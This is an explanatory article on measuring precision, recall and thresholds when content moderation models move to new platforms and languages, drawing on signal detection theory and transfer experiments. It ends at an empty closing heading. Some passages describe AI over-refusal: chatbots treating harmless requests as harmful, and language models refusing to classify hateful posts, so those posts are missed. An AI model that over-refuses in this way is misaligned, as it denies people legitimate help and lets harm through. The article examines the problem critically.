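# Precision, recall and missed harm when content moderation models move to new platforms and languages

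## What precision, recall and thresholds mean in content moderation

Content moderation means deciding which posts, comments and messages break a service's rules, and acting on those that do. Social networks, forums, games with chat and, more recently, chatbots all need it. On the largest platforms, software now makes most of these decisions. In *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026) write from inside Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, that automated systems decide essentially every item within their scope unless the law requires a human to decide. They add that people have moved from deciding cases to measuring how well the systems decide. A "moderation model" is any model that makes moderation decisions.

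Content moderation models usually do well on the kind of material their builders used, but they can fail when moved to a different platform or language. Some then flag very few posts, meaning they label few as harmful or rule-breaking. Most of the posts they flag are harmful, so the model looks accurate to anyone who checks only the removed posts, even though most of the harmful posts stay up. Other models flag far too many posts. A handful of terms distinguish these failures, and nearly all of them are based on sorting posts into four groups and counting the posts in each.

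### From a post to a score to an action

Most moderation systems work in two steps. A model scores how likely a post is to break a particular rule, often on a scale from 0 to 1. Other software then acts on the post if its score is above a fixed value, called the threshold. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes one model that predicts whether a post is, for example, hate speech, and a separate system that determines whether to delete the post, demote it (show it to fewer people) or send it to human reviewers.

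Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2023), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, studied 412 million Facebook comments that American adults wrote in English in the summer of 2022, each with a score for violence and incitement. Facebook hid comments that scored above a lower threshold, and other people saw them only if they changed the default setting to show all comments. It deleted comments that scored above a higher threshold and warned the people who wrote them. A user's report could still lead to the removal of a comment that scored below a threshold, and other systems could exempt one that scored above.

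Human reviewers handle some of the posts that a model is unsure about. Meta (2024) sends them posts whose sentiment is unclear or whose meaning depends heavily on context, and they work through the queue by severity, among other factors. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, describes services that make flagged posts less visible while they await review, and that do the same to "borderline" posts that break no rule. A measure of how much harm a system catches therefore depends on which actions count. On Facebook in 2022, the same model caught more if hiding a post counted than if only deletion did.

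Different kinds of model produce the score in different ways. A trained classifier learns from thousands of posts that people have labelled harmful or harmless, and it outputs a number directly. Its definition of harm comes from those labels.

A prompted language model is a general-purpose model, the kind behind chatbots, that receives the rules and the post in a written instruction and answers in words, without being trained for the task. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) asked six such models to choose between (A) flagging a post and (B) not flagging it, and obtained a score from the probabilities behind their answers. A language model assigns a probability to each possible letter before it prints one, and the share assigned to "A" can serve as the score. Some providers hide these probabilities. OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini returned only a verdict and a rough self-rating of its confidence, which leaves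 a platform with little to adjust except the wording of the prompt. Wording is an awkward control because small changes can alter the kind of error a model makes. When Hu replaced the letters with "flag" and "do not flag", the model's main type of error reversed in four of twelve combinations of model and test set.

Guard models fall between these two. They are language models trained further to screen what goes into a chatbot and what comes out. Meta, for instance, made Llama Guard 3 from its general model Llama 3.1, and *ExpGuard* (2026) describes another, WildGuard, that judges the user's request, the safety of the reply and whether the reply was a refusal. A guard typically answers with a word such as "safe" or "unsafe". *OpenGuardrails* (2025) describes how to apply a threshold by flagging an item when the probability that the guard's first word will be "unsafe" exceeds a chosen value.

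Adjusting the threshold works less well for guards that write out their reasoning first. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), 99.8% of a reasoning guard's scores were at 0 or 1, so thresholds of 0.3 and 0.7 would give almost the same result. A guard that gave its label without reasoning had scores spread across the range, and its confidence matched how often it was right.

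### Ten thousand posts

Suppose that a platform receives 10,000 posts, of which 100 are harmful. Its model flags 50, and 45 of those really are harmful.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 45 | 55 | 100 |
| Harmless | 5 | 9,895 | 9,900 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged posts that are in fact harmful: 45 of 50, or 90%. Recall is the share of harmful posts that the model flagged: 45 of 100, or 45%. The 55 harmful posts that got through are false negatives, or misses, and the five harmless posts that the model flagged are false positives. The false positive rate divides those five by all the harmless posts, 5 of 9,900, which comes to about 0.05%. Prevalence is the share of all posts that are harmful, here 1%. (Meta's reports use the word differently, for the share of views that land on violating content.)

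Suppose the platform lowers its threshold, and the model now flags 200 posts, 80 of them harmful. Recall rises from 45% to 80%, precision falls from 90% to 40%, and the false positive rate rises to 1.2%. The model is the same, but it has a new operating point, which is the pair of recall and false positive rate that a given threshold or prompt produces. A platform can also raise its threshold. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced in January 2025 that the company's filters would need "much higher confidence" before removing content, and acknowledged that they would catch less as a result.

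Even a low false positive rate can greatly reduce precision when harmful posts are rare. On this platform, a rate of 1% means 99 harmless posts flagged, so even a model that caught all 100 harmful ones would have a precision of only about 50%. Services therefore tend to run their models at very low false positive rates. The reasoning guard performs poorly at such rates because its scores are bunched together, and at 1% it kept only about a tenth of its recall.

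Accuracy, the most familiar measure, is close to useless here. The model with 45% recall classifies about 9,940 of 10,000 posts correctly, an accuracy of 99.4%, but a model that never flags anything gets 99%. The model with the lower threshold catches 35 more harmful posts, yet its accuracy is 98.6%, lower than that of the model that flags nothing.

High accuracy can accompany low recall in real data too. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024), in *Operationalizing Content Moderation “Accuracy” in the Digital Services Act*, built a crude filter from ten keywords and ran it over 1.7 million comments from news sites, 5.9% of them toxic. The filter found a third of the toxic comments, with a precision of 58% and an accuracy of nearly 95%. Removing nothing would have been about 94% accurate. YouTube told the European Union that its moderation of user content in late 2025 had an accuracy of 98.9% and a recall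 of 0.15%, according to *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026). Both figures are available because the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) requires platforms to report accuracy, precision and recall, and requires the largest platforms to break them down by official EU language.

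Researchers often combine precision and recall into the F1 score, which is their harmonic mean. The first model above has an F1 of 0.60, but so would a model with a precision of 45% and a recall of 90%, which makes the opposite mistakes. Wei and colleagues object to summary figures because they hide whether a platform removes too much or too little. They also interpret the two errors under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, where a false positive infringes someone's freedom of expression and a miss can leave discriminatory content in place. On this view, setting the threshold means weighing one right against another.

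Recall also takes much more work to measure than precision. Measuring precision means rereading the 50 flagged posts, while measuring recall means finding the 55 harmful posts the model missed among 9,950 unflagged ones. A random sample of 200 unflagged posts would contain only about one. This extra work is a likely reason why, in the experience of Agarwal and colleagues, platforms typically report precision. Unfortunately, precision can stay high even when a model starts flagging far fewer posts.

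### Moving the model

Domain shift is a difference in platform, topic or rules between the data a model was built on and the data it is applied to. For example, a model built from comments on newspaper articles might be used to moderate chat in an online game. There, "I'm going to kill you" is mostly a remark about the game, and the real abuse comes in abbreviations that few newspaper readers would type. The model can therefore both flag harmless messages and miss abusive ones.

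Language shift is the same problem when a model moves to a new language or dialect. Many people text in Hindi using Latin letters, and a model trained on English posts has rarely seen those words, so it may miss a threat that it would have flagged in English. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) announces a move from systems that covered around 80 languages to ones that cover the languages of 98% of people online. A system that covers a language may still miss much of the harm in it, and only recall measured in that language can show whether it does.

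### Two opposite meanings of "cautious"

"Cautious" means opposite things for chatbots and moderation models. A cautious chatbot may over-refuse, which means treating a harmless request as harmful. For example, it might not explain how to get rid of a wasps' nest because the question contains the word "kill". Over-refusal resembles a false positive. A cautious moderation model, usually called conservative, flags little and so misses harmful posts. Wei and colleagues use the term this way when they write that a higher threshold makes a classifier "more conservative".

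Even specialists do not use "conservative" consistently. *FlexGuard* (2026) describes a guard model that scores risk from 0 to 100, with cut-offs of 20 for strict rules, 40 for moderate ones and 60 for loose ones. The paper calls the default cut-off of 40 "conservative".

A model trained to be careful as a chatbot is sometimes, but not always, heavy-handed as a moderator. In Hu's tests, Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of harmless items, including a sentence about how freeing it was to come out to one's parents, and missed only 8% of harmful ones. OLMo-2-7B, another general-purpose model of similar size, flagged 10% of harmless items and missed 54% of harmful ones, including "disabled children should not be allowed in public schools". All four dedicated guard models in the comparison raised fewer false alarms than the general-purpose models did on average, but Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful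 items and Google's ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. These rates come from English test sets of about 200 items each, half of them harmful and several designed to be tricky, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what any one would miss on a live platform.

A prompted language model may refuse to classify a hateful post because the post is hateful. This is over-refusal, since the request to classify the post was harmless. If the platform treats a refusal as "no flag", the hateful post is missed.

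### Four explanations for the missed harm

When a model's recall falls after a move, the simplest explanation is that the threshold is wrong. The model may still rank harmful posts above harmless ones but give everything lower scores, so that a threat that would have scored 0.7 on the old platform scores 0.3 on the new one and falls below a cut-off of 0.5. Lowering the threshold would then catch many of the missed posts while flagging few additional harmless ones. There is some reason to suspect this, because 0.5 is more a convention than a considered choice. In *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), which tests guard models on Southeast Asian languages and cultures, ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 3 reached their best F1 scores at thresholds near 0.1.

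Safety training is another possible explanation. After a language model has learned to predict text, developers train it further to follow instructions and decline harmful requests. That training could make the model more or less likely to call a post harmful, or teach it to refuse the task. This explanation applies to prompted models and guard models built on them, but hardly to older classifiers that never had such training. Comparing a model before and after the training, or under different instructions, would test it.

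A more serious possibility is that the model no longer recognises the harm. Its scores for harmful and harmless posts then overlap, and no threshold can separate them. Signal detection theory, a statistical account of how an observer distinguishes a signal from noise, treats this problem separately from a misplaced threshold, using d′ to measure how well a model separates the classes and c to measure how much evidence it needs before it flags a post. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (Yin and Zubiaga, 2021), a review, traces many misses to unfamiliar vocabulary. In one analysis it cites, rare or unknown words appeared in 30% of the misses on Wikipedia comments and 43% of those on Twitter. Hostile users also give ordinary words such as "Skype" and "banana" a hateful meaning, which a model that knows only the ordinary meaning cannot recognise. Those percentages come from models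 much weaker than today's, and Meta reports that its newer systems can follow regional code words and slang, but how far better models have reduced these misses needs to be measured.

Lastly, the new platform's rules may define harm differently. The model might then apply its old rules correctly and still miss content that the new rules count as harmful. This partly explains ShieldGemma's poor recall on BeaverTails, where it missed most of the harmful items. Its policy covers four types of harm, while the test set distinguishes fourteen. Datasets can also use the same label for different content. Yin and Zubiaga cite a comparison in which the posts marked "hate speech" in one Twitter dataset were very different from those marked "hate speech" in another. Someone has to give the model the new rules, through the prompt or newly labelled examples, because neither a better threshold nor a better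 grasp of the language will fix this mismatch.

More than one of these causes can affect the same model, and a drop in recall looks the same whichever is responsible. Separating them requires experiments that change one factor, such as the threshold, and hold the rest fixed.

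## How a shift can lower recall while precision stays high

Signal detection theory predicts how a model's error rates should change if a move has left its threshold in the wrong place, and how they should change if the model has stopped recognising the harm. Engineers devised the theory in the 1950s for electronic signals, and psychologists extended it to other judgements based on imperfect evidence. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) applies it to breast cancer, violent behaviour and cracks in aeroplane wings. The theory also fits moderation, where a post's score is the evidence. Harmful posts tend to score higher than harmless ones, but the two groups overlap because jokes and threats can look alike.

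### Discrimination and criterion

The scores of harmless and harmful posts can be pictured as two bell curves, with the harmful curve to the right. The threshold is a vertical line, and the model flags everything to the right of it. Recall is the share of the harmful curve beyond the line, and the false positive rate is the share of the harmless curve beyond it. Moving the line raises or lowers both rates together, so recall can rise without extra false positives only if the curves overlap less.

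Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the standard formulas, where H is recall and FA is the false positive rate:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −0.5 × [z(H) + z(FA)]

The function z converts a share into a number of standard deviations from the mean of a normal curve. A share of 50% becomes 0, 69% becomes about 0.5, and 31% becomes about −0.5. d′ is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. When d′ is 0, the curves coincide and the model does no better than chance. The criterion c is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between the two centres. When c is 0, the model has no bias towards or against flagging, and when c is positive, it is biased towards not flagging.

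Recall depends both on how well a model tells harmful content from harmless content and on how readily it flags content, so low recall alone does not show which is responsible. Stanislaw and Todorov note that factory inspectors often catch fewer faulty items over a workday. This is usually because they become less willing to call an item faulty, so remedies that assume they have become worse at seeing faults do not work. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares two small language models that had to decide whether a request called for a software tool. The models had almost the same balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on each kind of request), at 0.65 and 0.64, but one rarely used the tool even when it should have, and the other used it most of the time. They separated the two kinds of request about equally well but needed opposite corrections.

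### Two ways to lose the same recall

Suppose that on a model's home platform the scores of harmless posts average 0, the scores of harmful posts average 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. These are raw scores, not probabilities, so they can be negative or greater than 1. With a threshold of 1.5, recall is 69% and the false positive rate is 6.7%. On a balanced test, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless posts, precision is 0.69 / (0.69 + 0.067), or 91%. The model's d′ is 0.5 − (−1.5) = 2, and its c is 0.5.

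In Case A, the model moves to a platform where every post, harmful or not, scores 1 point lower, perhaps because posts there are shorter and short posts get lower scores. In Case B, only the harmful posts score 1 point lower, perhaps because the abuse there uses unfamiliar slang that makes it look more like ordinary chat.

| | Home platform | Case A: all scores fall by 1 | Case B: only harmful scores fall by 1 |
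|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 69% | 31% | 31% |
| False positive rate | 6.7% | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Precision on a balanced test | 91% | 98% | 82% |
| d′ | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| c | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Recall with the threshold at 0.5 | | 69% | 69% |
| Precision with the threshold at 0.5 | | 91% | 69% |

Recall falls to 31% in both cases, so measuring recall alone cannot tell them apart. In Case A the threshold is now too high for the new scores, and lowering it by 1 point restores every figure the model had before the shift. In Case B the same change restores recall but raises the false positive rate to 31%. No threshold can restore both figures, because the curves are closer together than before.

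The criterion c rises in both cases, although the threshold hasn't changed, because c depends on the midpoint between the curves, and the midpoint has moved. The midpoint was 1 at home, half a point below the threshold, and falls to 0 in Case A and 0.5 in Case B. A higher c after a move therefore doesn't show that a lower threshold would solve the problem, unless d′ has held steady.

Many papers also measure discrimination by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). The ROC curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold, and AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful post scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In the example, AUROC is about 0.92 at home and in Case A, and about 0.76 in Case B.

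### Precision depends on how rare the harm is

Harm is rare on real platforms, which lowers precision but leaves recall and the false positive rate alone. If π is the prevalence, then

precision = (π × recall) / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false positive rate)

Williams (2020), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, derives this relationship and notes that it seems not to be well known.

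Suppose 0.7% of posts are harmful, so that 10,000 posts include 70 harmful ones and 9,930 harmless ones. In Case A, the model flags about 22 of the harmful posts and 62 of the harmless ones, so its precision is about 26%, compared with 98% on the balanced test. In its home setting, with the same prevalence, it would flag 48 harmful posts and 663 harmless ones, a precision of 7%. In Case B, it would flag 22 harmful posts and 663 harmless ones, a precision of 3%.

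In Case A, a platform that checks only its flagged posts would see precision rise from 7% to 26% after the model moved. This would look like an improvement, even though the number of harmful posts left up more than doubled, from 22 to 48. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 would catch 27 more harmful posts and flag about 600 more harmless ones. In Case B, it would also catch 27 more harmful posts, but flag about 2,400 more harmless ones.

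The formula also lets a researcher estimate precision on a real platform from a balanced test. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) recommends plotting precision over the whole range of plausible prevalences. The estimate is unreliable when there are few false positives. With 1,000 harmless test posts, a false positive rate of 0.6% means about six flags. If chance had produced three flags instead, the estimated precision in Case A would be 42%, and with nine it would be 19%. The harmless test posts also have to resemble those on the platform, but test designers often choose tricky ones.

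When hate speech is rare, a model that ranks posts fairly well can still be too inaccurate for automated removal. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) found that, in every language studied, fully automated removal on Twitter would either take down large amounts of harmless content or miss a substantial share of the hate speech. Among the 0.5% of tweets with the highest hate scores, an average of 38% were offensive but did not target a protected group. The paper suggests using the scores to decide which posts human reviewers see first.

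### When the proportion of harmful posts changes

Prevalence affects the scores too. A model that outputs probabilities learns during training how common harm is, and this becomes part of every score. If harm is much more common on the new platform, the old scores will be too low. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, and Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, both derive the correction from Bayes' rule. It is simplest in odds, where a probability p has odds of p / (1 − p):

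new odds = old odds × (new prior odds / old prior odds)

The prior odds are the odds that a post is harmful before anyone has looked at it. Suppose a model was built on data in which 5% of posts were harmful, so the prior odds were 1 to 19, and it gives a post a score of 0.3, which is odds of 0.43. On a test where half the posts are harmful, the prior odds are 1 to 1, which is 19 times higher. The post's corrected odds are therefore 0.43 × 19 = 8.1, a probability of about 0.89. A threshold of 0.5 on the uncorrected score misses this post, although it is very probably harmful. Lowering the threshold on the uncorrected scores to 0.05 would be equivalent to correcting the scores and keeping the threshold at 0.5.

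The opposite mistake happens when a model trained on balanced data moderates a platform where harm is rare. If 0.7% of posts are harmful, a post that the model scores at 0.9 has only about a 6% chance of being harmful. Without correction, the model would flag far too many posts.

A change in prevalence cannot lower recall by itself. The model in the first example would also have missed the post with the score of 0.3 on its old platform, where leaving it up would have been reasonable because 70% of posts with that score were harmless. The new prevalence changes whether the old trade-off still makes sense. The proportion of harmful examples in the training data, however, can change a model's recall at the same threshold. Williams shows that, in principle, this proportion only shifts the threshold and does not change the ROC curve. In signal detection terms, it changes c but not d′.

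Often nobody knows the new prevalence. Saerens and colleagues estimate it without labelling any posts. Their procedure first corrects every score using the old prevalence. The average of the corrected scores is a better estimate, since calibrated probabilities should average out to the true proportion. The procedure then corrects the original scores with the new estimate and repeats these steps until the estimate settles. On artificial data, with a small neural network trained on equal numbers of two classes, it estimated 14.7% for a class that made up 10% of the cases. Accuracy rose from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% that the true figure would have given. The overestimate is a concern for moderation, where the true figure may be below 1%. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) tested the procedure on Jev, a model that outputs probabilities instead of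 text. Calibration improved on two of five datasets, one of which was HateXplain, a collection of hateful, offensive and ordinary social media posts.

The correction assumes that only the mixture of harmful and harmless posts has changed, and that each kind looks the same as before. A move to a new platform or language will often break that assumption, and the correction can then make things worse. Suppose the model in the worked example had calibrated scores for a platform where half the posts were harmful, and Case A then occurred with that proportion unchanged. The procedure would treat the lower scores as a sign that harm had become rarer, estimate prevalence at about 12%, and push the scores down further. Recall would fall from 31% to about 7%.

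### When a high threshold is the right one

So far the example has treated the home threshold as correct. Whether it is depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let p be the probability that a post is harmful, C_FP the cost of flagging a harmless post and C_FN the cost of missing a harmful one, and let correct decisions cost nothing. Leaving the post up has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

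p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

This is a simple case of Elkan's general rule. The threshold is 0.5 if a wrongful removal and a miss are equally bad, 0.9 if the wrongful removal is nine times as bad, and 0.1 if the miss is nine times as bad. In Elkan's example, a bank sensibly declines a large card payment that is probably legitimate, because a fraud would cost much more than an annoyed customer. Swets and colleagues suggest that a doctor might act on a 5% probability of breast cancer.

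One platform can have several correct thresholds because the damage a mistake does depends on the action. Wrongly hiding a comment behind a setting does less damage than wrongly deleting it and warning the author, so it makes sense that Facebook's threshold for hiding was lower than its threshold for deletion. The right threshold also depends on the type of harm, so a platform might delete a suspected death threat at a score of 0.2 but a suspected insult only at 0.95.

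A high threshold can also be right simply because harm is rare. Swets and colleagues give a version of the rule, which they credit to Peterson, Birdsall and Fox in 1954, that uses the heights of the two curves. Leaving out the benefits of correct decisions, it is best to flag a post when

height of harmful curve / height of harmless curve > (harmless share / harmful share) × (C_FP / C_FN)

If 0.7% of posts are harmful and a miss is as bad as a wrongful removal, the harmful curve has to be 142 times as high as the harmless one at the best threshold. For the model on its home platform, that threshold is about 3.5, which gives a recall of 7% and a precision of 66%. Any lower threshold would do more harm than good if the two errors were equally bad, even though a recall of 7% seems very low. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a wrongful removal, the best threshold falls to about 2, recall rises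 to 51%, and precision falls to 13%. Whether recall is too low therefore depends partly on how bad a miss is compared with a wrongful removal. Meta made its preference between the two errors explicit when it raised its thresholds in 2025.

The rule also gives different results for Case A and Case B. On a platform where half the content is harmful, the original threshold of 1.5 is best if a wrongful removal is about 2.7 times as bad as a miss. In Case A, where all scores shift down, keeping the threshold at 1.5 makes sense only if a wrongful removal is 20 times as bad, a ratio nobody chose. In Case B, 1.5 is still the best threshold at the original ratio of 2.7, even though the platform loses more than half of its recall. Lowering the threshold would be a mistake by the platform's own standards, so it needs a better model instead.

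The cost-based threshold works only with calibrated scores, which are hard to get. In *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026), a language model without task-specific training rated 142,658 comments for toxicity. It ranked them reasonably well, with an AUROC of 0.79, but its probabilities were far too high. When it gave a probability of 0.97, on average only 49% of human raters thought the comment was toxic. A platform using a cost-based threshold of 0.9 would therefore delete comments on which people were about evenly divided. Recalibrating the scores against human ratings roughly halved the calibration error on ordinary traffic.

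Researchers often avoid weighing missed harm against wrong flags by choosing the threshold that gives the highest F1, which tends to favour flagging. *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers* (2026) cites a proof that, for a perfectly calibrated classifier, the best threshold for F1 is half of the best F1. A classifier that can reach an F1 of 0.6 should use 0.3, so a best threshold below 0.5 is not a sign that a model is too conservative, but one far below half of the best F1 is. The guard models that did best on Southeast Asian material at thresholds near 0.1 would have been calibrated only if their F1 there had been about 0.2. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should judge classifiers over a range of thresholds and prevalences. They found that papers at major machine learning conferences mostly use a fixed threshold or a fixed number of top-scoring items.

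### How far to trust d′ and c

The formulas assume that both curves are normal and equally wide, and a single pair of recall and false positive rate can't show whether they are. Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 for harmful posts and 1 for harmless ones. With the same centres of 0 and 2, a threshold of 0.5 gives a d′ of 1.5, and a threshold of 2.5 gives a d′ of about 2.2, so raising the threshold makes the same model look better. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested three language models on factual questions and found unequal widths in every condition. Moderation scores may be different, but it is safer to compute d′ at several thresholds or to use AUROC, which doesn't assume any particular shape.

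A very conservative model may flag no harmless posts, which makes its false positive rate 0 and the z-score of that rate minus infinity. A common fix, which Stanislaw and Todorov describe, is to add 0.5 to the number of flags and 1 to the number of posts in each group. Suppose a model catches 45 of 100 harmful posts and flags none of 100 harmless ones. The fix gives a d′ of about 2.5. If the model had flagged none of 1,000 harmless posts, d′ would be about 3.2. Much of a high d′ can therefore come from the size of the test.

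Finally, c depends on the posts in the test. Dong and colleagues point out that a criterion computed from yes-or-no labels can't be compared across benchmarks, because each benchmark has its own mix of easy and difficult examples. If a test's harmless posts are full of quoted slurs, its harmless curve sits further right than that of a test made of holiday photos and recipes, so the same model with the same threshold gets a lower c on it. To show that a move caused a change in c, a researcher needs similar kinds of posts from both platforms, and getting them is often the hardest part of the experiment.

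### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | d′ | c | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores fell and the threshold stayed put | Unchanged | Rises | A lower threshold restores recall at the old false positive rate |
| Safety training changed the model's readiness to flag | Roughly unchanged | Rises or falls | The same model has a different c before and after the training |
| The platform treats refusals as "no flag" | Falls | Rises | Leaving refusals out restores d′ |
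| The model no longer recognises the harm | Falls | Usually rises | No threshold restores both rates |
| The new rules define harm differently | Falls against the new labels | Usually rises | d′ recovers when people relabel the posts under the old rules |
| Only the prevalence changed | Unchanged | Unchanged | Recall is the same and precision differs |

If safety training changes only how readily a model flags posts, c should move and d′ should not. Instructions often have this effect. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, found that system prompts changed 13 models' willingness to refuse much more than their ability to tell safe requests from unsafe ones. Refusals to classify posts can lower d′ as well. Suppose the home model refused to process 30% of the harmful posts it would otherwise have flagged, and handled harmless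 posts as before. Recall would fall from 69% to 48%, d′ would fall from 2 to about 1.5, and c would rise to about 0.8. The model would appear to have become worse at recognising harm, though it may have recognised it as well as before.

A change in a platform's rules can also lower recall. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) scored the same models against several definitions of harm. Recall was consistently high when the definition depended on what a text says on the surface. When harm depended on the writer's intent, recall dropped substantially on two of the datasets, especially for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2. A platform that moved from a rule about abusive words to a rule about intent would see recall and d′ fall even if the posts stayed the same. Relabelling a sample under the old rule would show that the model still applies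 that rule well. A separate test is needed to show whether it could apply the new rule if the prompt explained it.

Real moves will often combine these causes. Suppose harmless scores fall by half a point and harmful scores by a full point. Recall is again 31%, d′ is 1.5 and c is 1.25. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 brings recall back to 69%, but the false positive rate is then 16%, compared with 6.7% before the move. The threshold explains part of the lost recall here, and how much depends on how many extra false positives the platform will accept.

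## Experiments that move a model to a new platform or dataset

Most experiments on moving a model use existing collections of labelled posts. Researchers train a classifier on one collection and test it, unchanged, on another, often from a different platform. They compare its precision and recall on the second collection with its results on posts from the first that were held back from training.

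This design is easy to run, but the two datasets differ in topic, writing style, the share of harmful posts and the definition of harm, as well as in platform. The share and the definition can vary even when the posts are the same. One popular dataset contains about 25,000 tweets that annotators sorted into hate speech, offensive language and neither. Shahi and Majchrzak (2024), in *Hate Speech Detection Using Cross-Platform Social Media Data In English and German*, count only the hate speech as harmful, which is 6% of the tweets. Wullach, Adler and Minkov (2020), in *Towards Hate Speech Detection at Large via Deep Generative Modeling*, drop the offensive tweets, which raises the share to 15%. Larochelle and Khoury (2020), in *Generalisation of Cyberbullying Detection*, count the offensive tweets as harmful too, which raises it to 83%. *Self-Train, Then Buy* (2026) also counts a tweet as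 hateful if most annotators called it offensive and at least one called it hate speech. Such tweets make up nearly 70% of those it counts as hateful.

Differences in a model's scores between platforms can also come from how researchers picked the test posts. *Cross-Platform Chinese Offensive Comment Detection via Dual-Threshold Hard Example Mining* (2026) samples 500 posts from each of four Chinese platforms. The Weibo and Xiaohongshu posts are comments on trending topics, while those from Tieba and Zhihu come from an older dataset and include adversarial, long and implicitly toxic texts. A model may therefore do worse on Zhihu because the sampled posts are harder.

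Some of the reported drop comes from inflated scores on the original dataset. Early studies reviewed by Yin and Zubiaga found that hate speech classifiers lost about 30 points in F1 when they moved between datasets. Mistakes in the original experiments had raised the scores of two of the best-known classifiers. One experiment extracted features from the training and test posts together, and the other duplicated rare examples before splitting the data, so copies of the same post could end up in both the training and test sets.

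### Classifiers trained on one collection

Wullach and colleagues trained the same neural network separately on five English collections, four of tweets and one of posts from Stormfront, a white-supremacist forum. The network flagged any post that scored above 0.7. On held-back posts from the collection it was trained on, its precision averaged 0.91 and its recall 0.55. Across ten tests on a different collection, precision averaged 0.54 and recall 0.15, and recall was below 0.2 in eight of the ten. In the most extreme case, the network caught about seven of nearly 400 hateful tweets. Its precision was 0.875, but it flagged only about eight tweets.

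Precision fell by more than a third on broadly the same test posts. If the only problem had been a threshold that was too high for the new scores, precision should have risen, as it does in the worked example where every score falls by the same amount. The network had probably become worse at telling hateful posts from harmless ones, though nobody varied the threshold after a move to check.

In a second experiment with a similar result, Wullach and colleagues used GPT-2, an early text generator, to write 100,000 hateful and 100,000 harmless posts in the style of each training collection. Training on these as well raised average recall after a move from 0.15 to 0.43. Because half of the added posts were hateful, a larger share than in the originals, some of the gain must come from the network flagging more posts. But that alone would have lowered precision, which instead rose slightly after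 a move, from 0.54 to 0.56. The extra variety seems to have helped the network recognise hate that was not in its original training data, even though people who checked a sample of the posts generated as hateful agreed with the label only 65% of the time.

Larochelle and Khoury ran a larger experiment, testing every classifier on each of eight collections from Twitter, Wikipedia, a news site, Stormfront and other sources. Average recall was 0.74 on the collection a classifier was trained on and 0.42 on the others, while average precision fell from 0.72 to 0.55. The breadth of the training data made a large difference to recall on other collections. Classifiers trained on the two largest collections, which each label six kinds of abuse, averaged 0.66, compared with 0.27 for those trained on the four smallest.

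Classifiers transferred worst to Stormfront. Those trained elsewhere caught about a sixth of its hateful posts, and only about a third of what they flagged was hateful. According to Larochelle and Khoury, the classifiers failed to recognise much of the hate because it relies on racist idiom, such as a remark about someone's "African blood", and contains none of the usual slurs. They explain the false positives by a difference in rules. Slurs also appear casually in posts that the annotators labelled harmless, because their definition required a deliberate attack on a group.

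They also measured AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold. For classifiers moved between collections with little shared vocabulary, it ranged from 0.55, barely better than chance, to 0.95. A new threshold could therefore have greatly improved some of these classifiers but barely helped others.

### Adding outside data

Shahi and Majchrzak tested a milder move. They labelled 1,892 English YouTube comments, trained a classifier on 70% of them, and then added posts from other platforms to the training data. They used the same test comments throughout, half of them hateful and half harmless.

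| Added training data | Precision | Recall | Harmless comments flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.62 | 0.73 | 45% |
| Wikipedia comments | 0.68 | 0.30 | 14% |
| Tweets about women and immigrants | 0.84 | 0.38 | 7% |
| Tweets labelled for racism and sexism | 0.71 | 0.82 | 33% |
| Posts from Gab, a lightly moderated network | 0.67 | 0.85 | 43% |
| Tweets from a 2019 research competition | 0.52 | 0.95 | 86% |

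Recall thus ranged from 0.30 to 0.95 depending on which outside collection was added. The competition tweets made the classifier flag more readily and the Wikipedia comments less readily, but d′ was about 0.6 with either, slightly below the 0.7 it had without them. Someone who saw only the recall figures would wrongly conclude that the competition tweets had made the classifier much better at detecting hate than the Wikipedia comments had. The racism and sexism tweets did improve it, raising d′ to about 1.4.

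The test set had at most about 570 comments, and Shahi and Majchrzak report a single result for each mix, so small differences mean little. But the gap between 0.30 and 0.95 is too large to be due to chance. In German, adding tweets raised recall from 0.82 to 0.92 and lowered precision from 0.67 to 0.59.

### Guard models in eight domains

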